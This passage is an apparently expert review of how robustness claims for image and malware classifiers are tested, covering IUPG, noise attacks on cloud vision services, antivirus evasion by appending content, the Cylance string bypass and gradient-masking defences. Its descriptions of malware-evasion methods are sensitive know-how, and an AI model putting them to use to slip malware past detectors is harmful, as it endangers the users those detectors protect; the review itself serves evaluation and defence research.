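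Besides being a weak single-step test, FGSM may be a weaker attack on IUPG than on the baseline, because the two losses give the attacker different information. With softmax, the gradient of the loss pushes hardest towards the wrong class that already has the highest probability. In IUPG, the push towards a wrong class depends on how quickly −log D changes with the raw distance d. The size of this slope is

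(1 − D²) / D

The slope is 3.1 at a distance of 0.3 but only 0.004 at 3.5. By contrast, the term that keeps an image close to its own prototype has a slope of 1 + D, which always lies between 1 and 2. FGSM therefore mostly moves a correctly classified image away from its own prototype, and the positions of the other prototypes barely affect the direction. Moving away is not enough to make the classifier predict the wrong digit, because the image must also end up closer to another prototype.

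Rounding can make the problem worse. With the usual 32-bit numbers, D rounds to exactly 1 once d exceeds about 9, and the slope can then become exactly 0. d can easily reach 9 when it is the sum of 32 coordinates with adjustable weights. An attacker who tries to steer an image towards a particular distant class may then get no usable gradient even if a suitable change exists, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

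An attacker who knows how IUPG works can avoid the flat part by using the raw distances. Bounding never changes which prototype is nearest, so the attacker can look for a perturbation that moves the input away from the correct prototype and toward the closest wrong one. Running PGD from several random starting points would make the test even stronger. If IUPG kept its lead over the baseline in that test, more of the lead could be attributed to the prototypes. If the lead vanished, the FGSM result would mostly reflect a loss function that is hard to attack in one step.

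The same test would be useful after adversarial training, because a network trained on single-step noise may learn to resist that step but remain vulnerable to others. Kutt and colleagues combine IUPG with FGSM training to show that the methods are compatible. Their results support that claim better than any claim about resistance to attackers in general.

### Who can check the results

The malware data are private and include scripts from VirusTotal, exploit kits from a large security company, and URLs from commercial filters and web traffic. Other researchers can collect similar material, but they cannot retrain both networks on the same files or inspect the labels. Kutt and colleagues counted a script as malicious when at least three of the products on VirusTotal flagged it, a threshold they found reasonably accurate. Some errors will remain, and new or rare malware is especially likely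 to be flagged by fewer than three products.

Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells security services that use IUPG, and its summary of the study ends by recommending them. This interest makes an outside test more valuable, particularly for the append results, where the reported advantage is largest and the data are least accessible. It is not evidence that the measurements are wrong, and several design choices favoured the baseline.

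No independent replication of the study appears to have been published. The image part would be the easiest to repeat. The demonstration code from Palo Alto Networks downloads MNIST, generates Gaussian noise and random strokes, and trains an IUPG network with one prototype per digit. It requires an old version of TensorFlow and doesn't cover JavaScript or URLs. Anyone repeating the comparison would also have to train the cross-entropy baseline, and could add the network with yes-or-no outputs with little extra work.

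## Observations of deployed image and malware classifiers

Outsiders can test a commercial classifier without its training data or code by sending it altered inputs and recording the verdicts. Such a test covers the whole product, including any filters and rules around the classifier. But the tester rarely knows which model produced a verdict, and the company can replace that model without notice. A conventionally trained version of the same product is also seldom available as a baseline.

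### Impulse noise on Google's image service

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested the API, which returns a list of labels for a picture, finds faces and reads text. They used its public demonstration page on 7 April 2017. For each picture, they started with impulse noise at a density of 5% and raised the density in steps of 5 percentage points until all the labels were completely different from the originals.

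For 100 ImageNet photographs, the noise density needed to change the service's labels averaged 14.25%, and 35% was enough for every photograph. The service labeled a teapot "Biology" at 10% and an airplane "Bird" at 20%. It stopped detecting faces at a higher average density, 23.8% across 40 portraits. Gaussian noise gave similar results, but the paper doesn't report how much was needed.

The noise affects each of a pixel's three colour values independently, so a density of 14.25% alters about 37% of the pixels. People could still recognise the objects in the published examples, and the attack needed at most seven noisy versions of any photograph.

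Errors also began earlier than the average suggests, because the attack had not yet succeeded if the service returned even one original label among several wrong ones. Hosseini and colleagues did not test another network on the same noisy photographs, so the average does not show whether Google's classifier was unusually fragile.

They also filtered the noisy pictures before submitting them, using a weighted average of neighbouring pixels for impulse noise and a smoothing filter for Gaussian noise. The service then returned mostly the same labels as for the original pictures. For one photograph of a gazelle, the top labels were "Mammal" (92%) and "Gazelle" (91%). With 10% noise, they changed to "Ecosystem" (84%) and "Leaf" (65%). After filtering, they were again "Mammal" and "Gazelle", with the same scores as before.

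This suggests that the service did little effective filtering of its own at the time. But "mostly the same" is not a measured error rate, and each filter was suited to the noise it had to remove. In Yan and colleagues' ImageNet tests with procedural noise, simple smoothing filters had no effect.

### Four image services in 2019

In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) sent 100 cat photographs to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They used impulse noise at densities of 1% to 4% and counted an attack as successful when the top label was not "cat". They report success rates of about 100% for both impulse and Gaussian noise on every service except Amazon's, which labelled more than half of the images correctly across impulse noise, Gaussian noise, rotation and the removal of colour.

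The two tests counted success differently, so their results do not show that Google's service had become more fragile since 2017. On the clean gazelle photograph, "Mammal" was only one point ahead of "Gazelle", so a tiny change in confidence could have swapped them. Goodman and Wei's rule would count such a swap as a success even if both labels were right, as when noise moves "mammal" above "cat", whereas Hosseini and colleagues required all the labels to change. Google may also have replaced the model between the two tests.

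The success rates include errors that had nothing to do with noise. Without any alteration, the services labelled this many cat photographs correctly:

| Service | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 |
| Google | 97 |
| Clarifai | 97 |
| Microsoft | 58 |

Microsoft's service did not return the expected label for 42% of unaltered cat photographs, so an attacker who changed nothing would have had a 42% success rate. It labeled 98 of 100 photographs of other animals correctly, so it may have had a particular problem with cats or used a different word for them.

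The amount of Gaussian noise is also uncertain. Goodman and Wei describe their settings of 0.05 to 0.20 as variances, but their formula squares them, as if they were standard deviations. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was between 0.22 and 0.45 if the settings are variances, and between 0.05 and 0.20 if the formula is right. Noise in the first range is severe, but many people would barely notice noise at the low end of the second.

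The researchers suspect that Amazon cleaned up images before classifying them, but training on noisy images could produce the same result, and an outsider can't easily tell the two apart. The researchers couldn't retrain any of the services to test a defence, so they used their own VGG19 network with four animal classes. Training it on altered images lowered its accuracy on clean ones only from 99.5% to 98.5%, a difference of two images in a validation set of 200. The task was also far easier than labelling arbitrary photographs.

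Goodman and Wei also blended the cat photographs with a background picture. The attack succeeded nearly every time when the cat contributed 10% to 20% of the brightness. A person might still find the cat, but a service that names the background is arguably right, because the background supplies at least 80% of the brightness. The noise tests are less ambiguous because random pixels don't introduce a second object.

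Both studies are old and don't describe the services as they are now. Li and colleagues tested commercial multimodal models more recently, but not with random pixel noise, so their results don't update these figures.

### Antivirus products under random changes

In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) compared four commercial antivirus products with two detectors they had trained themselves, MalConv and an n-gram model. The n-gram model looks for short byte sequences that are more common in malware than in benign files, or the reverse. The products' licences prohibited naming them in a comparison, so nobody else can repeat the test on the same four.

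The test used 1,000 malicious files. If a detector recognised a file as malware, the researchers applied a randomly chosen change that should leave the program working, such as adding bytes. They repeated this up to ten times, stopping if the detector classified the file as benign.

| Detector | Malware detected before changes | False-positive rate | Files that evaded after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
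| N-gram model | 98.7% | 7.9% | 3 |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 9.3% | 20 |
| Product 1 | 99.5% | 5.7% | 783 |
| Product 2 | 64.9% | 0.6% | between 215 and 783 |
| Product 3 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 130 |
| Product 4 | 91.9% | 6–7% | 215 |

The detection and false-positive rates come from the full test set of about 80,000 files. Product 3 looks slightly better in the last column than it should, because it probably missed almost 200 of the 1,000 files initially, and those could not count as evasions. Of the files each product initially detected, roughly 16% evaded product 3, 23% evaded product 4 and 79% evaded product 1.

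One possible reason for product 1's result is that it already had fingerprints of many of the test files. An antivirus product can recognise known malware by a fingerprint of the exact file, which no longer matches if a single byte changes. Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that the vendors had probably seen the test files before. They would have preferred to test all the detectors on malware that appeared after a fixed date, but they had no access to old versions of the products or the dates when files first appeared.

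The learned detectors had the advantage of a looser threshold, at which they flagged 8% to 9% of benign files. That rate would be unacceptable in most products. Fleshman and colleagues found that the changes moved the learned detectors' confidence by less than 1% on average, which suggests that the threshold is not the whole explanation. Still, small changes can matter when the threshold is high. A fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.991 would reverse a verdict at a threshold of 0.995, but not at 0.5.

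To keep their files private, the researchers also switched off any cloud features that might have uploaded them, so the products ran without their full detection capability. They had also avoided products that advertised themselves as mainly based on machine learning. The experiment therefore compares two learned detectors with the local part of four more traditional products, and provides little evidence about learned detectors on the market.

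Fleshman and colleagues conclude that their detectors appear truly immune to this kind of change. The number of evasions stopped rising after three or four changes, and an algorithm that learned which changes to make did no better than random choice. But neither approach used the network's gradient. Suciu and colleagues, who did use it, had much more success against MalConv.

In a second test, the researchers used the n-gram model to find the stretch of 1,024 to 2,048 bytes that mattered most in each of 40,000 malicious files, then overwrote it with random bytes or with bytes from a benign program. Only 0.13% of the files evaded the n-gram model, while all four products detected fewer files than before. This test is weaker evidence than the first because overwriting can destroy the malicious part of a file, so a product that calls the file benign may be right. Fleshman and colleagues argue,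 however, that broken malware is still worth detecting.

The learned detectors did much worse when the researchers compressed programs with a common packing tool. The n-gram model's false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 25.2% and MalConv's from 9.3% to 31.9%, probably because most of the packed files in their training data were malicious. Product 1 instead missed more malware, with its detection rate falling from 99.5% to 60.8%.

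The detectors also failed when the researchers hid malicious code inside 13,560 benign programs. The n-gram model flagged 15.3% of the infected programs, compared with 14.9% of the same programs when clean. Product 4 did best, flagging 32.9% of the infected programs and 10.8% of the clean ones. When the researchers trained the n-gram model specifically to recognise programs altered in this way, it did so with 97.6% accuracy, so the signs were present in the bytes but too rare in the ordinary training data. A detector can therefore be very stable when someone adds harmless content to malware and still miss a small malicious part in a harmless file.

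### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber reported that adding certain strings to malicious files made Cylance's commercial detector classify most of them as benign. According to the CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the detector used a neural network, and the method reportedly worked on about 85% of the files tested. In Cylance's own tests, it worked on 50%. The notice doesn't give the number of files behind either figure, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the choice of malware, the counting method or chance.

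The researchers studied the product and found strings it relied on too heavily, partly because of a feature meant to recognise trusted software. A test with random text could easily have missed this weakness.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and pointed out that the product had other defences, such as script and memory controls. Both descriptions can be true, because another component might still stop a file when it runs, even if the classifier labels it benign. The published success rates don't measure how often that would have happened.

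Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering and changed the model to detect when some features had too much weight. It patched the product on 21 July, three days after the public report, and customers' installations updated automatically. The 85% figure therefore describes the product before the patch, and neither notice gives a success rate for the new version.

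The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific strings and make similar bypasses harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for manipulation. It based this on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. The forecast was reasonable given how other defences had fared, but it was not based on tests of the patched product.

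### IUPG on real-world scripts

The evidence on IUPG in use comes from the company that sells it. Kutt and colleagues also ran the IUPG network and the larger cross-entropy ensemble from their injected-script comparison on more than 5 million scripts from popular websites. They set both thresholds to falsely flag at most 0.005% of the benign scripts in the laboratory test set. That is at most 28 of 576,000 scripts, so a few unusual ones could have shifted either threshold. At the same rate, 5 million benign scripts would produce about 250 false alarms, but the live rate could be quite different.

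They then looked up every detection on VirusTotal. More security products tended to flag IUPG's detections as malicious. This suggests that the ensemble's lead on the laboratory test set did not carry over to scripts from the web, though this comparison is also unmatched.

Agreement among other products is also an imperfect check. A script that few of them flag could be a false alarm, but it could also be new malware, which is what a customer most wants a detector to find. Palo Alto Networks describes two scripts from the same malicious campaign, only one of which was already in VirusTotal. Kutt and colleagues also looked up only scripts that a detector had flagged, so the check could not reveal malware that went unflagged.

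In the injected-script comparison, IUPG made 2,259 detections and the ensemble made 76. The size of the collection is unknown, but if all of IUPG's detections were correct, the collection held at least 2,259 injections, and the ensemble found at most 3.4% of them.

The number of independent successes may be much smaller than 2,259. Palo Alto Networks notes that a single campaign can generate many unique scripts, and it found similar copies of one phishing script on more than 60 websites. If a few campaigns account for most of the collection, recognising one more of them could add hundreds of detections. Counting campaigns as well as scripts would show whether IUPG's advantage held across many campaigns. How the company found the injections also matters, because a collection built using IUPG's own alarms would favour IUPG.

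The company's figures for live use are larger but harder to interpret. In a September 2021 post, it reported that IUPG-trained models had detected over 130,000 malicious scripts and flagged over 240,000 URLs between mid-April and mid-May. Customers had tried to visit those URLs at least 440,000 times. These counts show that the company used the method at scale, but they don't include the number of scripts scanned, the number of false alarms or what a conventional network would have found in the same traffic.

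A count of detections also does not measure misses. To estimate those, the company would have to examine a large random sample of the scripts it had let through. If one in 10,000 of those scripts were malicious, a sample of 10,000 would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

Changes to the malicious part itself can also cause misses. According to Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, rewriting scripts changed the verdict of one of the company's own deep-learning detectors to benign 88% of the time.

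## When a lower error rate counts as lower vulnerability

A network can make fewer errors in a noise test because it is more robust, but also because its threshold is lower, because it is more accurate on all inputs, or because the attack failed for technical reasons. Outsiders who test a commercial product can seldom tell these causes apart, since they have no baseline network to compare it with. Researchers who train both the network and a baseline can distinguish them if they design the comparison to account for the other causes.

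### What a fair baseline needs

The two networks should have the same training data, the same false-positive rate (FPR) on clean inputs, the same architecture and, as far as possible, the same number of weights. If the new method adds weights, the researchers can widen the baseline network until the counts match. Both networks also need the same amount of tuning and the same exposure to noise.

In append tests, a lower error rate and an equal FPR on clean files don't quite show that a network is less vulnerable. If the researchers append benign content to some malicious training files but to no benign ones, the network may learn that any file with appended content is malicious. Appending content would then rarely change its verdict from malicious to benign, but the network would raise false alarms on harmless files with extra content. The researchers can check for this by appending the same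 content to benign test files and measuring the FPR again.

Noise designed to fool a network has to be computed separately for each network tested, because examples that fool the baseline put the baseline at a disadvantage. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes how strong this effect can be. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images did hardly better than chance on it. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A collection of noisy images that fooled the baseline could likewise make a new network seem more robust than it is.

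Even a perfectly matched baseline answers only one question, so a study usually needs several:

| Baseline | What a lead over it shows |
|---|---|
| Standard training | The method as a whole helps |
| Noise augmentation (noisy copies with their correct labels) | The method does more than expose the network to noise |
| Noise class | The method does more than let the network reject an input |
| Adversarial training | The method beats the usual defence against computed noise |

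The IUPG study included a version of each, but spread them across different experiments. A method can be useful without beating all four. For example, it might match adversarial training while using less computation.

Thermometer encoding shows how a defence can seem to help when it isn't compared with adversarial training alone. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-step scale. Its developers hoped this would make networks less linear. They combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with computed noise. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced this to 30% with a stronger attack. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the network more vulnerable. Comparing the defence only with a conventional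 network would have hidden this, because such attacks can reduce a conventional network's accuracy to about 0%. Athalye and colleagues think the combined network did worse because its training used only the weaker attack.

A matched baseline shows what caused a gain, but Arp and colleagues warn that if a study compares only nearly identical networks, readers can't tell whether a simpler method would have done as well. They recommend adding simple models and, where possible, methods that involve no learning. For append attacks, one option is a rule that removes unused content from the file before the detector processes it.

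### Defences that only hid the gradient

Gradient masking hides a network's errors from gradient attacks without removing them. The flat part of IUPG's bounded distance could cause it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed that they resisted white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, using only changes of a size that each defence was supposed to withstand.

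The masking had three causes. Some defences included steps such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. Others changed the input or the network at random, so the gradient differed each time. The rest used such long chains of calculation that the gradient became far too small or far too large. Athalye and colleagues overcame these obstacles with smooth approximations, averages over the randomness and reformulations of the problem.

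Two of the broken defences relied mainly on randomness. One switched off some of the network's activations at random, and its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 8 brightness levels out of 255. The other resized and padded each ImageNet picture at random. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted it as successful only if the network misclassified the same picture ten times out of ten.

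Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who guesses a single random pattern, so these results also weaken their case for removing malware features at random. The results don't affect Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing, because its certificate holds against every attack within the certified radius.

The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The standard form kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its developers' claims.

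### Checks on the attack itself

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned such experiences into a checklist. Several of its checks compare an attack that ought to be stronger with one that ought to be weaker:

- An attack with many gradient steps should cause more errors than one with a single step.
- An attack with full access to the network should do better than one without gradients.
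- A larger permitted change should cause more errors, until the network is only guessing. If every pixel value may move by half the brightness range, for instance, any picture can become plain grey.
- Computed noise should succeed more often than random noise of the same size, even if the tester tries 10,000 or more random draws per image.

If the results violate one of these rules, the attack is probably not working properly, so a low error rate under it is not evidence of robustness.

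Computed noise does far more damage to ordinary networks than random noise. In Sutton and colleagues' tests on German traffic signs, a gradient attack succeeded on 77% of the test images. Only 0.36% of those images changed class under any of 2,000 random changes up to twice as large as the attack's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*, found a similar contrast in TinyLlama, a small language model. They added either random noise or FGSM noise of equal size to the numbers that represent its input words. The FGSM noise reduced accuracy far more, on some multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing.

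Passing the random-noise check is weak evidence that a gradient attack is working well. Fawzi and colleagues' calculation implies that random noise must be hundreds of times longer than the best computed noise to change the classification of a full-size photograph. A gradient attack could therefore lose most of its strength to masking and still easily beat random noise, so the check detects only gross failures.

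Another check is to double the number of gradient steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original number was too small. Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing the parts of the network that are supposed to make it robust and attacking what remains. If it still looks robust, something else is interfering with the attack.

Carlini and colleagues stress that a study can satisfy the whole checklist and still be wrong, because the attack has to suit the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues confirmed this a year later in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They defeated thirteen defences from major conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

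### AutoAttack and RobustBench in 2026

Automated tests can still set a minimum standard. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of PGD that use different losses, and a third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradient and can therefore reveal gradient masking. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks. Because the settings are fixed, the developers of a defence can't weaken the test by choosing them badly.

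The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, covered more than 120 evaluations. The leaderboard's rules exclude networks that use randomness or an optimisation loop when they classify an image, since these features often hinder gradient attacks without making the network much more robust. The organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and they list both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy that anyone has found.

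An entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table shows why the second number matters. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds an operation to a network that has already undergone adversarial training. The original network is also in the table, so this is a well-matched comparison:

| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| With MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

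MeanSparse appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.1 percentage points. Under an attack that accounted for its extra operation, its accuracy was 0.4 points lower than the original model's, which may not be a real difference.

AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as such, and several other recent papers discuss how to use or supplement it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computing time by leaving out one of the four attacks and testing only a quarter of the images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than on the leaderboard. This difference doesn't matter when every network in a comparison gets the same shortened test, but it could change the outcome of a comparison with a published score. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that inconsistencies between robustness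 tests can also distort their results, and ranks different implementations of attacks by how well they find errors.

The RobustBench leaderboard lists only robust networks, so readers can't see how much less accurate they are than conventional networks on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) supplies that baseline. It reports that the newest robust networks are closer to conventional ones than early robust networks were, but that the gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

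A leaderboard score also applies to only one way of limiting the noise. The tester may limit how much each pixel changes, how many pixels change or the total length of the change. Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, found that robustness can differ a lot between the first two limits, and that every network and defence they tested was vulnerable. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between robustness scores under different limits for ten leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The paper's automatic detector of masked gradients recognised 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from roughly 60% to nearly 100%.

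### Gains beyond higher accuracy

A network that is more accurate on clean images will usually be more accurate on altered ones too. The relative corruption error on ImageNet-C deals with this by subtracting the clean error rate. Taori and colleagues instead estimate how accurate a conventional network with the same clean accuracy would be on the altered images. They tested 78 conventional ImageNet networks on both kinds of images and fitted a trend line, β. The effective robustness of a network is its distance above or below the line:

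effective robustness = accuracy on altered images − β(accuracy on clean images)

Suppose conventional networks with 80% clean accuracy typically get 60% of noisy images right, and those with 85% get 68% right. A new training method raises one network's clean accuracy from 80% to 85% and its accuracy on noisy images from 60% to 70%. We would expect 8 points of that 10-point gain in noise from the higher clean accuracy alone, so the network's effective robustness is the remaining 2 points.

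A method can also have high effective robustness and still be useless. If retraining lowered clean accuracy to 70%, the trend would predict 45% accuracy on noisy images. A retrained network that got 55% of them right would have an effective robustness of 10 points, even though the original network got 60% right. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on altered images after the method is applied, which is −5 points here. A useful method needs positive values for both.

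In a test on neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their clean accuracy predicted (their effective robustness). But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a conventionally trained ResNet-50 (a relative robustness of −8.5 points).

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks and found that robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to computed noise. These networks date from 2020 or earlier, but the result is a good reason not to describe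 a gain in robustness to noise as a gain in robustness generally.

A study with only two networks has no trend line. The researchers could make one by training the baseline on progressively smaller subsets of the data. In Taori and colleagues' experiments, networks trained this way were less accurate but stayed on the ImageNetV2 trend. This may also work for noise, though the trend could depend on the architecture. For malware, the line would relate the detection rate on unaltered files to the detection rate after data is appended, with the false positive rate held constant.

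### Average and worst-case flip rates

Suppose a baseline detects 980 of 1,000 malware samples, and a tester appends 20 different benign fragments to each of the 980, for a total of 19,600 trials. If the verdict flips to benign in 9,800 trials, the average flip rate is 50%. If a noise-robust network detects the same 980 samples and its verdict flips in only 980 of the 19,600 trials, its average flip rate is 5%, a tenth of the baseline's.

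An attacker with 20 fragments needs only one that works. If the trials were independent, with a 5% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success against the noise-robust network would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Against the baseline it would be almost exactly 100%. By this worst-case measure, the noise-robust network protects about a third of the samples, which is an improvement but much less than a tenfold one.

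Trials on the same sample are not independent, however. Malware that scores just above the threshold may flip with almost any fragment, while other malware may never flip. The same 980 flips can therefore mean very different things:

| How the 980 flips are distributed | Samples with at least one flip |
|---|---|
| All 20 fragments work on 49 samples | 49 (5%) |
| Independent trials | about 629 (64%) |
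| One fragment works on each sample | 980 (100%) |

The network with the lower error rate can even be the more vulnerable one. If the baseline's 9,800 flips came from 490 samples on which every fragment worked, an attacker would succeed against it with half of the samples. If the noise-robust network had one flip on every sample, the attacker would succeed with all of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an example as a failure if any of the attacks works on it, which avoids this problem. A study of append attacks should report this count alongside the average and the number of tries.

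The correlation also affects the margin of error. If all 19,600 trials were independent, the 95% interval around a flip rate of 5% would be about ±0.3 percentage points. If every sample either always flipped or never did, the 20 trials on a sample would contain no more information than one. The interval would then be ±1.4 points, as for 980 trials. In between, a standard formula divides the number of trials by

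1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of trials per sample and r is the correlation between two trials on the same sample. With m = 20 and r = 0.3, the 19,600 trials are worth about 2,900, and the interval is ±0.8 points.

A tester who doesn't know r can use the bootstrap, which means drawing 980 samples at random with replacement from the original 980, keeping all 20 trials of each sample together, and recalculating the flip rate. The spread of the flip rate over thousands of such draws gives the interval. To compare two networks, the tester calculates both flip rates from each draw and records the difference. If many samples are near-copies from one malware campaign, the tester should draw whole campaigns instead of individual samples. If all samples received the same 20 fragments, the result may also depend on which 20 were chosen.

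### Malware that the detector already missed

Because a flip rate leaves out malware that the detector missed at the start, it can make a weak detector look robust. Suppose two detectors have the same FPR and the tester appends one fragment to each of 1,000 malicious files:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before the append | 980 | 600 |
| Flips | 49 | 12 |
| Flip rate | 5% | 2% |
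| Missed after the append | 69 of 1,000 | 412 of 1,000 |

B has the lower flip rate because it detects only the most obvious malware, which added content can't easily disguise. A detects those 600 files and another 380 that are harder to recognise. If 6 of A's flips are among the 600 and 43 among the 380, A's flip rate on the files both detectors recognise is 1%, half of B's.

The figure in the last row of the table matters most to a user. The flip rate on the shared files is better for judging how stable the verdicts are, but it leaves out the difficult malware, so a study needs both figures.

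### Realistic security data

Arp and colleagues found problems with data selection in 90% of the 30 security papers they reviewed. In 73% of the papers, the researchers had at least partly trained on information that would not be available in practice. This often happens when researchers mix old and new files, so that the detector trains on malware that appeared after some of the test files. Training files should be older than test files, and in an append study the same goes for the benign fragments. Labels for new malware may change as antivirus products catch up, so Arp and colleagues suggest waiting until the labels are stable.

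A detector's error rate also depends on where the test files come from. Arp and colleagues' Android detector, which had learned to recognise apps from Google's store, detected 96.4% of the malware from Chinese markets. When the malware also came from Google's store, the detection rate fell to 84.6%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because ten in every eleven apps were benign.

The test set should also have a realistic ratio of malicious to benign files, or the harm from a higher FPR may go unnoticed. For example, noise-robust training might leave the detection rate at 95% but raise the FPR from 0.1% to 0.2%. If half the test files are malware, the share of alarms that are correct barely changes, from 99.9% to 99.8%. With one malicious file per thousand benign ones, that share falls from 49% to 32%. The extra false alarms could easily cost a company more than the added robustness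 is worth.

The noise in the test should also differ from the noise in training. To support a claim of general robustness in images, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing on random rotations, common corruptions and Gaussian noise of increasing strength, none of which should appear in training. A malware study could hold out whole sources of benign content from training and test with longer fragments than those used in training.

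### Why simple noise tests are still worth running

So many defences have been broken that one might conclude only adaptive white-box attacks are informative. Carlini and colleagues come close to this view, writing that non-adaptive tests are "of very limited utility". They point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion tries. Arp and colleagues also recommend white-box attacks where possible.

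But simple tests have practical advantages. The append test above takes 19,600 classifications, whereas a gradient attack with 1,000 steps on the same 980 files takes 980,000 gradient calculations. Tests that use random or benign content also work on commercial products and on detectors without gradients, such as those built from decision trees. Kotyan and Vargas chose gradient-free attacks partly to compare very different classifiers. Gradient masking also can't distort the result of a simple test, because the test doesn't use gradients.

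Simple tests also match what many attackers can do. A malware author can copy code from a harmless program without knowing the detector's weights, and camera noise occurs without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues say an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the conditions the defence's developers stated. If developers claim only that benign fragments seldom change a verdict, an attack that succeeds with bytes chosen using gradients doesn't disprove that claim, though customers would want to know about it.

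A simple test is most informative when the network fails it, because a more computationally intensive attack is then unnecessary. When the network passes, the result supports a narrow claim, and Athalye and colleagues ask developers to make such claims specific enough for others to test. For an append test, the claim could be that an attacker with 20 benign fragments of up to 10,000 characters succeeds on 30% of detected malware at a false positive rate of 0.1% on newer files, compared with 60% against the best baseline.
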